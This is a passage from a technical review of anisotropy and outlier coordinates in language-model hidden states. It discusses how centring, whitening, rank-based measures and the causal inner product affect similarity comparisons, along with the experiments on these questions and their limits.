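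Timkey and van Schijndel tested whether correcting the coordinates makes similarity between vectors better reflect similarity in meaning. They used four collections of word pairs with human similarity ratings, 4,577 pairs in all, and represented each word by its average vector over 200 to 500 sentences. Standardising the vectors improved agreement with the ratings in every layer of all four transformers except BERT's early layers. Centring alone also helped in most models, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant coordinates also have exceptionally high variance.

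After standardising, similarities computed from the later layers matched human ratings about as well as those from the middle layers, or better. Earlier studies had concluded from raw cosines that the last layers lose word meaning, but the information was still there, masked by one to five coordinates.

In their zeroing test, removing the dominant coordinates hardly changed the predictions of GPT-2 and XLNet. They avoided rescaling the other coordinates by zeroing the removed coordinate's gain and bias in the layer normalisation. But they tested only the last four layers, and a coordinate that is useless at the end of the network may have been useful earlier.

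### Dominant coordinates that carry the task

Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, argue that dominant coordinates can hold information a model needs. They fine-tuned eight models on five tasks with two labels each, such as telling positive from negative film reviews. They then kept only the coordinate with the highest variance and classified each example by whether its value was above or below a threshold.

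In GPT-2 this lowered the average score only slightly, from 81.9 with the full model to 79.7, and the score on film reviews fell from 91.8 to 91.7. ALBERT's average fell from 85.4 to 80.1, but the drops were larger for BERT, from 83.6 to 69.4, and RoBERTa, from 88.2 to 71.2. Even in BERT, another coordinate sometimes nearly matched the full model. On QNLI, the coordinate with the fifth-highest variance came within 0.6% of the full model's score.

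Coordinates with more variance generally classified better on their own. This is expected, because fine-tuning on two labels tends to pull the examples into two groups. The direction from one group to the other then accounts for much of the variance, and any coordinate that lies largely along it can separate them. Rudman and colleagues also found that the outlier coordinates from pretraining persist through fine-tuning, and that GPT-2's top three stay exactly the same. So fine-tuning seems to encode the label partly in coordinates that were already large. This is good evidence that standardising a fine-tuned model's coordinates can shrink the direction that matters most, but weaker evidence about what those coordinates did before fine-tuning.

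Roh, Cho and Kim (2026) make a stronger claim in *Embracing Anisotropy*. They argue that in models not fine-tuned for a single task, coordinates with massive activations work as detectors for particular subjects. They tested this on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, by setting one coordinate at a time to zero in every layer. Removing the coordinate that most affected each subject lowered accuracy, on average, from 56.5% to 42.0% in Gemma-2-2B and from 73.3% to 22.0% in Qwen3-8B, below the 25% expected from guessing.

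Picking the worst of several thousand coordinates exaggerates the damage, since each subject had only 50 test questions and a single question changes the score by two points. But Roh and colleagues also ranked coordinates by average size on separate questions. The hundred largest included 89% of the ten most damaging, and removing the largest lowered accuracy by 11.4 points on average, so selection can't explain the whole effect. Later layers normalise the hidden states after the removal, so rescaling might explain more of it, as in Jha and colleagues' removal test.

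The tokens that activate these coordinates are more suggestive. In a question about cellular respiration, Gemma's coordinate 2106 was most active on words such as "ATP", "respiration" and "phosphorylation". Coordinate 1046 responded to numbers and symbols in mathematics questions. Coordinate 334 reached 2,048 on the marker that opens the text, but its next-highest values were on the first word and on topic words such as "biology". So a coordinate can produce a huge offset at the first token and still carry information about the subject at other tokens.

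Roh and colleagues then tried steering, which adds a vector to the hidden states to change a model's behaviour. Steering only the large coordinates gave better accuracy than steering all coordinates in 34 of 57 subjects. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that favourable would occur about 9% of the time. The experiment suggests that steering the large coordinates is enough, but it is only weak evidence that this works better than steering all of them.

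### A drop in isotropy when the model decides

The role of the dominant directions can also change from one layer to the next. Coskun and colleagues found a sharp fall in IsoScore, which they call the "isotropy cliff", in models answering multiple-choice questions. At the layer where it happens, the hidden states of questions with the same answer letter cluster together. In Qwen3-8B, accuracy on a set of easy science questions was 33% when answers were decoded directly from layer 23 and 96% when they were decoded from layer 24.

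Larger drops in IsoScore went with higher accuracy, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between the change in log IsoScore and accuracy across models, question sets and prompts. This correlation could arise even if isotropy has no effect on accuracy. When a model can answer the questions correctly, it scores well and its hidden states separate by answer letter, which lowers isotropy.

To test causation, Coskun and colleagues deleted the ten widest directions at layers around the cliff. Doing this just before the cliff reduced accuracy very little, but at the first layer after it, accuracy fell by up to 40% and the clusters disappeared. This is convincing evidence that the widest directions carry the answer after the cliff and something less important before it.

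The experiment shows that the same correction can remove a nuisance at one layer and the model's decision at the next. It doesn't show that the model needs low isotropy as such. The centres of four answer clusters span at most three directions, so deleting the ten widest directions could easily delete the answer itself. "Isotropic" is also relative here, because IsoScore peaked at only about 0.012.

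### When rank-based measures beat cosine

A researcher can also leave the vectors uncorrected and choose a similarity measure that large coordinates cannot dominate. In June 2026, Parupudi compared nineteen similarity measures on nineteen encoders and seven datasets of sentence pairs with human labels. On the ten encoders with well-spread variance, the best alternative's rank correlation with the labels was only 0.001 higher than cosine's. On the nine anisotropic encoders, the gain was 0.055, and a single rank-based measure accounted for 0.053 of it.

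The rank-based measure replaces each coordinate with its rank within the vector and correlates the ranks. For example, the vectors (100, 3, 1, 2) and (90, 1, 3, 2) have a cosine above 0.999 because their first coordinates are so large. Their ranks are (4, 3, 1, 2) and (4, 1, 3, 2), which have a correlation of 0.2. In a vector with 768 coordinates, a single giant one would hardly affect the result. Measures that add up absolute differences instead of squares, such as Manhattan distance, also limit the influence of a large coordinate, though less strongly.

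The share of variance in the largest coordinate predicted how much the alternative measures helped, with a rank correlation of 0.86 across the encoders. In GPT-2, the extreme case, that share was 41% and the gain was 0.148. The geometry predicted the gain better than the training method did. E5-Mistral, which its developers trained for cosine comparison, still has a dominant coordinate and benefits from other measures. Multilingual BERT, which had no such training, has well-spread variance and does not benefit.

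Unequal variance across directions seems to be the main problem, rather than a mean offset. An offset doesn't affect Euclidean distance, which still did slightly worse than cosine on the anisotropic encoders. Deleting the ten directions with the most variance raised cosine's average correlation with the labels on these encoders from 0.32 to 0.42 and removed 87% of the alternatives' advantage. Deleting ten random directions removed only 10% of it. On the well-spread encoders, deleting the highest-variance directions made cosine slightly worse, so those directions carried useful information there.

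Anisotropy therefore determines when rank-based measures help, at least for agreement with human labels on short texts. But changing the measure doesn't turn a plain language model into a good encoder. Cosine averaged 0.60 on the well-spread encoders, far above the anisotropic ones' average with any measure.

### The causal inner product

Standardising, whitening and ranking are all practical repairs, which researchers judge by their results. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, looked for a principled reason to rescale the space. They begin with the last step of the network, where token i gets the score w_i·h. For any invertible matrix A and any vector β, replacing

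w_i by A w_i + β and h by (A⁻¹)ᵀh

adds the same number to every token's score, so softmax gives the same probabilities. The training loss depends only on those probabilities and therefore can't favour one version over another. Weight decay or the optimiser might, but not because of anything to do with meaning. Ordinary angles at the output thus have no guaranteed interpretation.

To choose among the versions, Park and colleagues require that concepts which can vary freely should be at right angles. Language and gender are an example, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover every combination of English or French with male or female. They assume that if someone draws a word at random from the vocabulary, its value on one such concept says little about its value on another. This assumption narrows the options to a family of inner products, and they use the simplest one:

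⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ C⁻¹ b,

where C is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, counting each token once. For differences between unembedding vectors, it amounts to whitening them and then taking the ordinary dot product.

Hidden states transform the opposite way, so the matching product for them is hᵀ C h′. This is the covariance, over all tokens in the vocabulary, between the scores that h and h′ give. The corresponding cosine is the correlation between the two lists of scores, so two final hidden states are alike in this sense if they raise and lower the scores of the same tokens. A coordinate that has no weight in the unembedding matrix doesn't affect either measure, however large it is, which fits what Timkey and van Schijndel found at the end of GPT-2.

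Even this measure needs a baseline. If all hidden states give common words high scores, the scores from different states will correlate whatever the context. The measure also weights thousands of implausible tokens the same as the few plausible ones.

Park and colleagues tested the idea on 27 concepts in LLaMA-2-7B. For 26 of them, the differences between paired words, such as "king" and "queen", pointed in a common direction. Most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal under the new inner product. They also made steering vectors by multiplying concept directions by C⁻¹, and added these to the final hidden state. After "Long live the", the male-to-female vector made "queen" the most likely next word, and "king" eventually dropped out of the top five.

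The near-right angles are weak evidence because whitening pushes almost all vectors towards right angles. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, which critiques this work and a follow-up to it, shows that "joy" words looked unrelated to sadness after whitening, instead of opposed to it. Random groups of words such as "toaster" and "penguin" were also nearly orthogonal to one another, and an untrained unembedding matrix gave similar results. In d dimensions, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of about 1/√d, which is 0.016 for LLaMA-2's 4,096 dimensions.

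The steering results don't provide independent support for the right angles either. Scores at the last step are linear in the hidden state, so a steering vector's effect on another pair of words is exactly the causal inner product between the vector and that pair. If that product is near zero, steering must leave the other concept almost unchanged.

This criticism does not undermine the argument that training leaves the angles undetermined, because that argument is algebraic. Its scope is limited, though, because Park and colleagues do not cover the middle layers and their method needs concepts that differ by a single pair of tokens. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) notes that a concept such as truthfulness has no obvious pair.

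### What a careful comparison requires

A raw cosine should be compared with the typical cosine between unrelated inputs at the same layer of the same model. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) measured the average cosine between the last hidden states of different prompts and found about 0.2 in a Llama and a Mistral model but about 0.8 in a Pythia model. A cosine of 0.7 would therefore indicate strong similarity in the Llama and Mistral models but below-average similarity in the Pythia model.

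The baseline also depends on the kind of input. In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) gave Mistral-7B prompts describing people from 169 demographic groups. The mean vector was 95% as long as a typical vector, which implies an average cosine of roughly 0.9. Much of that mean vector presumably comes from what the prompts have in common. Baseline inputs should therefore have the same format as the inputs under study and differ only in content.

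Centring needs a named reference sample for the same reason. In the worked example, the mean came from a large collection of sentences. If it had come from u and v alone, the centred vectors would have been exact opposites, with a cosine of −1, whatever the sentences meant. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) compares predicted with actual vectors after centring each set on its own mean, because the shared offset would otherwise dominate every similarity. This is sensible, but it also hides any error in the predicted offset.

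The order of centring and scaling also matters. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) found that scaling unembedding vectors to unit length before centring them almost destroyed the relation between their original and new dot products with the final normalisation's bias, while centring first preserved it. A shared offset adds the same amount to every token's dot product, but dividing each vector by its own length makes that amount differ between tokens.

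Reporting results both with and without centring and whitening shows how much a conclusion depends on them. In *Ablating Archetypes* (2026), centring lowered the average cosine between cluster centres in Pythia-160M from 0.36 to 0.002. Without centring, a researcher who counted a high cosine as agreement between two training runs would have credited that 0.36 to their method. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) tested whether a model's word associations help predict similarities between its hidden states. They did either way, but they raised explained variance by 0.018 with centring and 0.010 without.

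Robbani's results show that a corrected figure isn't necessarily the right one. He compared the distances between Mistral-7B's internal representations of different groups of people with differences in how those groups answer opinion surveys. Centring raised the correlation over all groups from 0.19 to 0.30, but lowered it within each of the three types of group he checked, such as combinations of age and party. The overall gain came from differences in scale between the types.

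To show that a model uses the similarity a measure reveals, a researcher has to change the direction in question and see whether the output changes. No measure can show this on its own. Parupudi also deleted random directions as a control, which helps separate the effect of deleting a particular direction from the effect of deleting any direction.

Robbani ran such a test by copying attention-head outputs from one group's prompt into another's. The geometry inside some heads matched the surveys well, with correlations of up to 0.63. But copying the outputs had no reliable effect on the model's answers at any layer for the type of group with the best match, and the effect was clearest for one of the types with the worst match. Replacing the group's whole description in the prompt moved the predictions by less than 2% of their error.

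Measuring accuracy alone can also miss directions that a model uses. When Coskun and colleagues deleted the ten widest directions in Qwen3-8B after its isotropy cliff, the answer clusters vanished, but later layers rebuilt them and accuracy fell only slightly.
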